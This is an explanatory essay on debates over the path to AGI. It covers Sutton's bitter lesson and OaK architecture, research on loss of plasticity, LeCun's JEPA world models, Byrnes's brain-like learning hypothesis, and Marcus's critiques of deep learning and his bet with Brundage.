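Sutton's view of how children learn is more extreme than his argument needs. He told Patel that infants learn by trying things, with no examples of how to move their eyes or tongues, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel brought up Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error. However, office workers learn most of what they know from other people.

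Sutton's better answer is the one he gave in 2019, that researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it and lose to those who don't. This gets some support from the self-taught Go network that overtook a matching network trained on human play. But AlphaGo, which learned from human games, still beat the world's best players, as Patel points out. Patel expects a system that starts with no human knowledge to win eventually, but thinks AGI may come first from one that does use it. He and Sutton therefore disagree mainly about which kind of system will get there first.

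### Rewards that a computer can check

Since 2024, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. xAI has apparently used as much compute for this as for pretraining. A model trained this way does have a goal, and Sutton partly admits this, telling Patel that mathematical systems "are in some way given that goal to find the proof". But he thinks mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, while an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

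Programming falls in between. A programmer who changes one part of a large program often can't tell what will break until it runs, yet by 2026 AI agents could translate a huge program into another programming language. The new proofs from that year weren't in any training data either. These results support Silver and Sutton's claim that learning from outcomes takes a system beyond the people it learned from. But they count against Sutton's claim that language models are the wrong place to start, because the systems that produced these results started as language models.

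The method is still limited to tasks with a checker. *Echo* (2026) describes the difficulty in open-ended digital work, where agents gather plenty of experience but no program can tell them whether they did what the user really wanted. Developers get around this by building practice environments for particular skills. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, this suggests that the labs expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. The essay also acknowledges that it may just be more efficient to teach every copy to use a web browser once than to have each one learn it separately.

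Patel calls these environments "human furnished playgrounds", and Rogers cites Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning now takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did. Some of the human work has moved from writing text to writing tasks and tests. How much this matters depends on how much training each hour of that work makes possible. One proof checker was used for 100 million proofs, which is about as close to Sutton's ideal as anything in the field. An environment that teaches a model to fill in one company's expense forms looks more like the old hand-built systems.

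### Two readings of one essay

Most of *The Bitter Lesson* is about what researchers write into their programs. If that is the lesson, language models are one of its best examples, because a transformer starts with no grammar, dictionary or facts, and it beat decades of systems that linguists had helped to build. Sutton's own examples support this reading, since they also relied on human work. In 2019 he praised speech recognisers for "learning on huge training sets", and people had transcribed much of that speech. People had also labelled the photographs used to train the vision networks he admired. If these systems followed the bitter lesson, it is hard to see why language models don't.

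Sutton ends the essay, though, by asking for agents that "can discover like we can" rather than ones that contain human discoveries. A pretrained language model contains more of what people have discovered than any earlier program. On this reading, it is an exception to the bitter lesson, although training it with reinforcement learning brings it closer to what Sutton asks for.

Even if large language models are an exception to the bitter lesson now, they could become an example of it later if something that relies less on people replaces them. "We just have to see," Sutton said of this at MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). It may take a while to find out. Jin's *When Will the Era of Experience Have Its ChatGPT Moment?* (2026) reports that in July Sutton gave a 10% chance that people would understand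 intelligence deeply by 2030, and 50% by 2040.

The ratio *R* used in the chess and vision cases could settle whether large language models follow the bitter lesson. The test would compare a system that starts from human text with one that learns only from experience, giving both the same growing amount of computation. But nobody has a system of the second kind that can do general work, and Sutton told his MIT audience that he couldn't yet show a large-scale example.

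## How would the proposed new architectures work?

Sutton has a design for an agent that learns only from experience, called OaK (Options and Knowledge). He set it out with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski as the eleventh of twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022). LeCun's proposed agent learns mainly by watching video. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks AGI will come from an undiscovered learning algorithm like the brain's. In all three proposals, the agent learns a world model and uses it to plan.

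### OaK in a kitchen

Imagine a household robot that earns reward for bringing its owner tea and loses reward for spilling it or stepping on the dog. It starts with camera images and motor signals, and has no concept of a kettle. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps by which an OaK agent would build up its knowledge:

1. **Form a feature.** The robot combines simpler signals into a new one, which happens to be high when the kettle has boiled.
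2. **Set a subproblem.** If the feature seems useful, the robot gives itself the task of making it high.
3. **Learn an option.** An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. Here the robot learns to fill the kettle, switch it on and stop when it boils.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** The robot learns what the option leads to, which is a kettle of boiling water about four minutes later.
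5. **Plan.** The robot treats "boil the kettle" as a single move and works out what to do before and after it.

Sutton compares the second step to play. At MIT he showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy and trying to make a sound happen again, as The Tech reported.

The steps would all run continuously and at the same time. A summary of Sutton's 2025 talk by the blogger galtay lists eight parallel processes, one of which tracks how useful everything is. If the robot has learned to rattle the cutlery drawer and this never helps in a plan, OaK deletes that option, its model and its subproblem, and tries a different feature. The agent could also combine options, such as walking to the table while keeping the tray level.

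Options make planning far easier. If making tea takes ten minutes and the robot sends ten motor commands a second, a plan consists of 6,000 commands. Even with only four commands to choose from, there are 4⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible plans. If the robot has 20 options and tea takes five of them, there are 3.2 million. The planner also doesn't need to try every sequence, because it can estimate the value *V* of each situation *s* from the situations that follow it:

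*V*(*s*) ← the largest value, over all options, of [reward during the option + *V*(situation where it ends)]

Suppose boiling the kettle and fetching the milk each reduce reward by 0.1, but boiling the kettle leads to a situation worth 0.8 and fetching the milk leads to one worth 0.6. The planner then values the present situation at 0.7 and boils the kettle first.

The choice of subproblem matters too, because the fastest way to the kettle may be over the dog. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep the original rewards in every subproblem. Apart from a discount for delay, their agent looks for the option that maximises

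reward along the way + *V*(*s*) + *b* × *x*(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation in which the option stops, *x*(*s*) is the feature's value there, and *b* is the size of the bonus for achieving the feature.

They tested this in a simulated grid with two rooms, a doorway between them and a penalty area where the agent lost 1 point per step. An option that reached the doorway by going around the penalty area made planning much faster, but one that took the shortest path made planning slower than having no options. The bonus also can't be too large. When they raised the bonus weight from 1 to 100, the agent went straight through the penalty area. Rewards in this grid lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, so with a bonus of 100, the agent loses about 1 point for every extra step, as much as for a step through the penalty area.

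These experiments left out the hardest part of OaK, which is getting the agent to create its own features and subgoals. The researchers chose the doorways as subgoals, gave the agent a ready-made feature for each square, and ran the steps one after another. It is much easier to build a robot with a built-in signal for "the kettle has boiled" than one that has to invent the signal. According to galtay, Sutton's slides list some of the work under "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Sutton still hopes the core of the design will fit in about five pages of code.

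### Networks that stop learning

Sutton told his MIT audience that the main reason he has no large example of OaK is that neural networks are bad at learning continually. They fail in two ways. In *catastrophic forgetting*, the robot learns to do the laundry and can no longer make tea, because the new training changed the connection strengths that making tea relied on. In *loss of plasticity*, the robot still makes good tea, but it can't learn to use the coffee machine its owner has just bought.

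Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, studied the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network to tell apart two categories of photographs, such as stop signs and school buses, then trained it on another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs drawn from 1,000 categories. The later pairs were no harder than the early ones. The network got up to 88% right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is far simpler.

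Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, trains the network in the usual way but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score *u* of each unit's usefulness:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w*s are the strengths of its connections to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is close to zero or its connections to the next layer are weak. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing ones to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disrupt what the network has already learned. It then exempts the unit from replacement for a while, because the zeros would otherwise give it the lowest score. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

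Continual backpropagation did better than the other methods on the pairs of photographs. In a second test, the researchers added picture categories five at a time until there were 100. By the end, a network trained the ordinary way was 5% less accurate than a new network trained from scratch, while one trained with continual backpropagation matched the new network. The researchers also trained a simulated ant to walk. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every time. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large connection strengths, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

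The penalty is an old and simple technique, and on its own it maintained plasticity on the photographs for at least 5,000 pairs. Without the penalty, continual backpropagation was very sensitive to its settings in the ant experiments. The tests also provide little evidence about forgetting. In the test with 100 categories, for example, the researchers kept training the network on the old categories. So the paper provides good evidence that loss of plasticity can be cured in fairly small networks, but forgetting needs a separate solution.

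Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" as well. His main idea is to give every connection its own *step size*, which sets how far one example can move it. He published an algorithm for this, IDBD, in 1992, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) writes it out for a simple linear predictor. If *δ* is the prediction error and *x* the input on a connection, the connection's strength *w* and step size *α* change as follows:

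log *α* ← log *α* + *θ* × *δ* × *x* × *h*

*w* ← *w* + *α* × *δ* × *x*

In these formulas, *h* is a running record of recent changes to *w*, and *θ* sets how quickly step sizes adapt. A step size grows when the latest correction points the same way as recent ones and shrinks when it points the other way. When the owner moves the mugs to another cupboard, the robot's corrections all point to the new cupboard, so it learns the change quickly, while its knowledge of how water pours hardly changes. This works for one layer, but OaK needs it to work in a deep network, where changing one connection alters what many others should do.

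Language models lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, rotating through eight languages, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round they measured how fast a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The three smallest also got worse when the eight languages were mixed together from the start, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause.

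Bigger models lasted longer. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

where *P* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary. A model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model of Chinchilla's size the formula gives about 60 trillion, over 40 times what DeepMind trained it on, although this stretches the formula to a model more than 200 times larger than any in the experiment. A company could therefore finish an ordinary training run without noticing the problem. A model that went on learning from its users for years might well run into it.

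Resetting the whole network isn't a good remedy for lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) reports that fully reset language models did no better on new text than models that had already lost plasticity, and proposes a gentler kind of reset. Sutton's co-founder Javed thinks his and Sutton's methods would also work for language models if used from the start of training. If he is right, the claim that AGI needs a new architecture would be weaker, because companies could add the methods to language models and answer one of Sutton's main objections without adopting OaK.

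### What Oak Lab has shown

Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in July 2026, aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, citing Oak Lab's website, that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton thinks deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

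Javed told Sequoia Capital that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current technology, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. By Sutton's calculation, chips double in efficiency every 18 months and so improve a hundredfold in ten years, which means the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts by then. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year instead, the gain over ten years is 58-fold and the same agent would need about 35 watts, which would be close enough. Building the 2,000-watt agent is harder, and Oak Lab hasn't shown one either. Its first research post tests one component of the design, comparing a version of IDBD for whole networks with ordinary training.

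OaK might need much less training compute than a language model. Suppose an agent with a trillion parameters learns from ten observations a second, using the usual six operations per parameter for each one. A year of experience would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Planning would add to this, perhaps a great deal, as would failed experiments along the way. But by Sutton's own bitter lesson, an OaK agent with a data centre should beat one running on 20 watts, so developers would still have an incentive to buy more chips.

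No results so far allow a comparison between OaK and language models on general tasks. Javed expects performance to get worse before it gets better, so poor early scores wouldn't refute the idea. A robot or software assistant would be good evidence for OaK if it worked for months without retraining, invented its own subproblems, kept its old skills, and ended up better at unfamiliar jobs than a language model with the same compute and the ability to keep notes.

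### Predicting what matters in a video

MuZero learned a model of board games and planned with it, so Sutton went too far when he told Sequoia Capital that AI has no examples of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim, saying that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. LeCun's former team at Meta has a system that at least comes close to doing so.

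LeCun calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose the household robot watches someone pour tea. A model that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to predict the shape of every ripple and wisp of steam. Those details can't be predicted from the earlier frames, so the prediction with the smallest average error is a blur of all the possibilities. Language models avoid this problem because they can assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary, but there are too many possible next images to do the same for video.

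A JEPA first turns the video into a *representation*, a list of numbers that describes it, and makes its predictions there. If *x* is the video so far and *y* is what comes next, training reduces

error = distance between Pred(Enc(*x*)) and Enc(*y*)

The network Enc produces representations, and the network Pred predicts the next one. Enc can leave out the steam, which is unpredictable, and keep the level of tea in the mug.

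But it can also leave out everything. If Enc produces the same numbers for every video, the predictions are always perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. The usual way to prevent it is to calculate Enc(*y*) with a second copy of the network, which changes slowly and isn't directly trained to reduce the error. This works well in practice, but the reasons aren't entirely clear. In 2025 LeCun and Randall Balestriero proposed a more principled method, which penalises the network unless its representations spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud, so they can't all end up at the same point.

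To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal, such as a mug on a tray, but it doesn't need a reward or instructions in words. It converts the picture into a representation, then uses Pred to predict the results of many random sequences of movements. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, tries variations on them, carries out the first movement of the best one, and looks again.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The team then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that predicts the effects of actions. This version controlled robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. It did considerably better than Octo, a model that learned by imitating human operators. Planning each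 action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using a model that generates video. But for these tasks people still chose what OaK calls subproblems. A person had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal, so the robot didn't work out for itself that it should grasp the object before moving it.

LeCun expects a lot from video because it contains so much information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old is much better at picking up objects. Children can also touch things, which may matter more than the number of bytes.

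JEPA would probably still benefit from large compute. V-JEPA 2 had only about a billion parameters, but it improved as the team enlarged the model and gave it more video. Comparisons with language models are hard to interpret, partly because the team connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. The combination did very well for its size in 2025, but this shows that the two approaches work well together, not which is better. Meta also tested whether models could tell if a video showed something physically impossible. V-JEPA 2 and other leading models of the time scored close to chance, while people were almost always right. Better evidence for JEPA would be a robot that makes tea in an unfamiliar kitchen from a picture of the finished cup, more reliably than a robot run by a language model with the same amount of robot data.

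LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. The Tech reported in May 2026 that he had raised over a billion dollars for it. V-JEPA 2 was Meta's work, so its results support the approach but are not evidence of what the new company has achieved.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to scale to AGI. He thinks the human brain runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm, and that AGI will arrive when researchers work out that algorithm or something similar. On his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns a world model from experience. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies built-in drives such as pain, hunger and an interest in other people. In a robot with this design, the part with built-in drives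 would register a burn from a kettle as bad, and the learning part would learn what kettles are and how to avoid being burned.

His main reason is that humans invented language, farming, mathematics and spacecraft without an older civilisation's internet to train on. Human brains evolved for a life without any of these things, so their learning algorithm must be very general. He argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating what humans have already worked out, which doesn't show that the models could have worked it out themselves.

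Some biological evidence supports Byrnes's view. The cortex looks broadly similar from one region to another, and in people born blind, areas that normally process vision take on other tasks, such as reading Braille. The human genome also holds only about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually, so it must encode something more compact, such as a learning rule and some drives. But regions of the cortex do differ in their cells and wiring, and 750 megabytes is enough to encode many useful built-in assumptions, so the brain's algorithm may be less simple than Byrnes hopes.

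The history of invention is also weaker evidence than it looks. Inventing spacecraft took billions of people and thousands of years, so a fair test of language models would run many copies for a long time. The new proofs of 2026 also count against any claim that AI systems can only repeat what people already know, though Byrnes can reply that a proof is a much smaller achievement than building a new science from nothing.

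Byrnes's proposal could need the least compute of the three. He has guessed that about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would be enough to match a human brain, which a single modern AI chip exceeds. Thirty years of learning at that rate would take about 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of Chinchilla's training compute. Other estimates of the brain's computation go up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and thirty years at that rate would take about 160 times Chinchilla's training compute. Finding the algorithm could also take many expensive failed attempts.

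Nobody has found the algorithm yet, so there is no system to compare with language models. Byrnes thinks the algorithm could look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes them, which makes the lack of results so far only weak evidence against his hypothesis, but also makes the hypothesis hard to test in advance. The clearest support would be a program that learned to talk and reason from about as much language as a child hears, which is under 100 million words by the age of 13, or less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's training text.

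## What does Marcus say deep learning cannot do, and has it held up?

A child who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", without separate lessons. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought *systematicity*, and argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks could not explain it. A symbolic system that can represent one of these sentences can also represent the other, because both use the same symbols and the same rule for combining them. A network might store them as unrelated patterns, and nothing in its design stops it from learning only one.

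Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network that thought systematically would simply be implementing a symbolic system, much as a chip implements a program. This makes their position hard to refute, because a network's success would also count as evidence for symbolic systems.

Marcus tested the argument with experiments. In one, seven-month-old babies listened for two minutes to made-up syllables in a pattern like "ga ti ga". Afterwards they could tell new syllables that followed the pattern from ones that broke it. They seemed to have learned that the third syllable matches the first, whatever the first is. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that this takes *variables*, mental placeholders that any value can fill, like *x* in algebra. Attaching a value to a placeholder is called *variable binding*, and he thought the neural networks of the time couldn't do it.

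### Fifteen becomes fourteen

His simplest demonstration dates from 1997. As Marcus (2018) recalls in *Deep Learning*, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied those correctly, along with some even numbers that weren't in the training set, such as 6 and 14. But when he gave them 15, they output 14, and adding units or layers didn't help.

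In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, and every even number ends in 0. Training changes a connection in proportion to the input it carries. The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so its connections never changed, and the network learned to output 0 for the last digit every time. It had learned each digit separately, whereas a person would learn one rule and apply it to all of them.

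The network's answer was still consistent with the training examples, because "copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" fit them equally well. People find the first rule more natural. The network lacked an inductive bias towards it, but a different design can supply one. If the network used the same connection strengths for every digit, as a convolutional filter does for every part of a picture, it could learn copying from the first three digits and would then apply it to the fourth. Marcus accepts that convolution solves this kind of problem for objects that move around a picture, but says the solution isn't general.

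Attention is more flexible. A transformer can learn to repeat the name at the start of a story, whatever that name is. This ability is at least close to having a variable, and Marcus's 1997 networks had nothing like it.

### The 2018 critique

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* lists ten problems with the field. Marcus regarded many of them as versions of the problem in his copying experiment, where networks did well on inputs similar to their training examples and badly on inputs that were less similar. He granted that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique, but his complaint was about what networks learn from the data actually available.

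One of Marcus's criticisms was that deep learning needs too much data. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A reader can work out at once whether any friend has one, but the networks of 2018 had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. This part of the critique has dated quickly, since language models from GPT-3 onwards can learn new tasks from their prompts. They can do so only after pretraining on far more text than any person reads, so they still need a lot of data.

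The evidence that deep learning extrapolates poorly was stronger. DeepMind's networks had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but a newer version failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle up slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about a short passage. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the passage, such as a fictional result from another football game, cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

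Marcus also objected that networks learn correlations without any built-in notion of cause. Taller children know more words, for example, but their height isn't the reason. He said networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the teenager set the record, although "the Atlantic" is next to the verb. He added that nobody could see how a network reached its answers, which matters if it is making medical diagnoses.

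Marcus was most clearly wrong about common sense. He gave the example of whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that deep learning had "little to offer such problems" and that entirely different tools were also needed. Ordinary chatbots have answered such questions for years. There has been much less progress on opacity. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders still knew little about how it works, and noted that it seemed harder to monitor than earlier models.

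Marcus's conclusion in 2018 was milder than his reputation suggests. He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with other tools, particularly symbolic methods.

### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity directly in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their benchmark, SCAN, pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with the sequence of actions it calls for. For example, "walk twice" goes with WALK WALK.

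When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. In a harder test, the networks trained on "walk twice", "run and look left" and thousands of similar commands, but saw "jump" only on its own. A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow the command "jump twice", but the network that had done best overall got only 0.08% of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, networks trained on short action sequences got at best about a fifth of the longer ones right.

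Accuracy rose to about 90% after the networks were trained on a few dozen examples of "jump" inside longer commands. They could therefore learn to combine "jump" with other words, but they needed training on many combinations, so the problem was inefficiency rather than a complete inability.

Five years later Lake and Baroni published a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn in *Nature*, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used a standard transformer and changed its training. In each of 100,000 practice episodes, the network got a few examples from a new made-up language, then had to carry out new instructions in that language. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings. It had to infer from the examples what a word like "dax" meant in that episode and use that meaning wherever the instruction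 called for it, which is very much like binding a variable.

On a test with nonsense words and coloured circles, 80.7% of the answers from 25 people matched what strict rules would produce, compared with 82.4% of the network's. The network also made similar kinds of mistakes. With a version of this training, it got more than 99% of SCAN's jumping commands right, but it failed completely on action sequences longer than those it had practised.

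This is good evidence against the claim that neural networks can't be systematic, since the network's design was ordinary. A supporter of Marcus can answer that the researchers had to train it on 100,000 carefully chosen exercises to make it systematic. People don't need those exercises, though the people tested in the laboratory already had decades of practice with language.

### Kiwis and towers

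By 2024 language models were scoring around 95% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suspected that these scores partly reflected memorization. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Many of the smaller models did noticeably worse on the new versions, while the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed.

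Every model did worse on a second test, in which the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the weakest model and about 17 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model.

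Jia and Liang had found the same weakness in 2017. A system that understood addition perfectly should have ignored the detail about the small kiwis, even though schoolbook problems rarely mention anything irrelevant, which gives a reader some reason to think it matters. The better models did ignore it more often. The researchers didn't test people on the same questions.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from another Apple team, went further by testing reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs take 127 moves and 10 take 1,023.

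Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed almost completely on hard ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs but almost never with ten. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had space for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

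The paper, which Marcus greeted as a possible knockout blow, had weaknesses. Alex Lawsen replied within days in the half-joking *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed a Claude model as its first author. He pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for not solving them. A 15-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, and writing them all out would have exceeded the models' output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one.

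The output limit doesn't explain the failures at ten discs, because 1,023 moves at roughly ten tokens each take about 10,000 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. Occasional mistakes could explain much of the failure. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time finishes 7 discs in 53% of attempts and 10 discs in 0.6%. On a graph, that would look like a sudden collapse even if the model used the correct method throughout. The model would still have failed at a task that a first-year programming student can automate.

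These scores are now out of date. OpenAI reports on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The model has also helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. The agents that translated a 500,000-line program in 2026 completed far more steps than a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires, though they could run the program and fix what broke.

### Right on average, right every time

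Several Google DeepMind researchers think that failures of this kind follow from how models learn. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, compare two goals. If *e*(*x*) is a model's error on input *x*, and *P*(*x*) is how often that input turns up, the goals are to reduce

average error = sum over all inputs of *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

worst-case error = the largest *e*(*x*) for any input

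Suppose a model gets one sum in a million wrong. Its average error is 0.000001, but its worst-case error is 1, the same as for a model that gets every sum wrong. Training reduces the average error, while logical deduction requires a worst-case error of zero, because one false step can ruin a proof.

György and colleagues cite an experiment on simple reasoning problems that transformers had the capacity to solve. The trained models solved every new problem from the same source as the training problems, but did no better than chance on problems that the researchers had generated in a different way. This closely matches Marcus's diagnosis, since the network was capable of solving the problems but training didn't find the solution. György and colleagues add that newer models often fix the failures reported in earlier papers, and that people then find new failures of the same kind.

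They disagree with Marcus about the remedy, because they want a different goal for learning systems and don't insist on adding symbols. Their standard is also too strict for AGI as most people define it. Well-educated adults make mistakes in arithmetic and use a calculator when accuracy matters.

### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. If a wall means that progress stops, he has been wrong each time.

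The 2022 essay's argument was better than its title. Marcus (2025) reprints two of its central paragraphs in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. In one, he argues that getting better at predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, and in the other, that scaling laws, like Moore's law, are observations that may stop holding, not laws of nature. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves written that their scaling curves must flatten eventually. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered the essay at the time, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

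Marcus's more careful claim is that scaling will never make language models reliable enough. At the end of 2025, he said he had predicted that problems with invented facts, reasoning and unusual cases would persist even with more data. Nobody can test this prediction cleanly, because companies changed their methods while they scaled up.

In February 2025, Marcus predicted that reasoning models would work less well on open-ended problems than on mathematics and programming, where a computer can produce endless checked examples. He had noticed that everyone was demonstrating the models in those two fields. The prediction has held up well, since the most impressive results of 2026 are mostly proofs, programs and discoveries of security holes. But he also called the improvements of that period "mild", which is hard to say of those that followed.

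Optimists' short-term forecasts have often been worse. The annual review *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated AI, though people who make such forecasts tend to be optimists. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review marked as mostly false.

Some of Marcus's later forecasts will be hard to score. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, lists his forecast that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029, though he allows that other architectures may do better. If he counts every model with a code tool as impure, there may be no pure models left to test. However, his forecast that the breakthroughs still needed for AGI will take at least a decade could be proved wrong. He made it in a 2026 interview summarised in Antithesis'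 *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026).

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet Musk that he was wrong about AGI (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk didn't take the bet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did agree to a bet, on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. They say that four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four are at the limit of human ability. In the order they give them, the tasks are:

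1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
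7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Each has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. Without that promise, the odds would make sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning.

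A panel of judges will decide, and can allow about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Ten entirely separate systems, one for each task, wouldn't count. The two men left out robotics, so AI could meet the terms without doing any physical tasks. If AI manages the first six tasks, Brundage still needs two of the last four. The proofs plus any one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would be enough.

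Early forecasters favoured Marcus. As of January 2025, the 54 participants in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. Forecasts on a related Metaculus question put the chance that AI could convert arbitrary proofs before 2030 at 90%.

Marcus also predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this prediction correct and said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He isn't a neutral judge, and the panel hasn't ruled.

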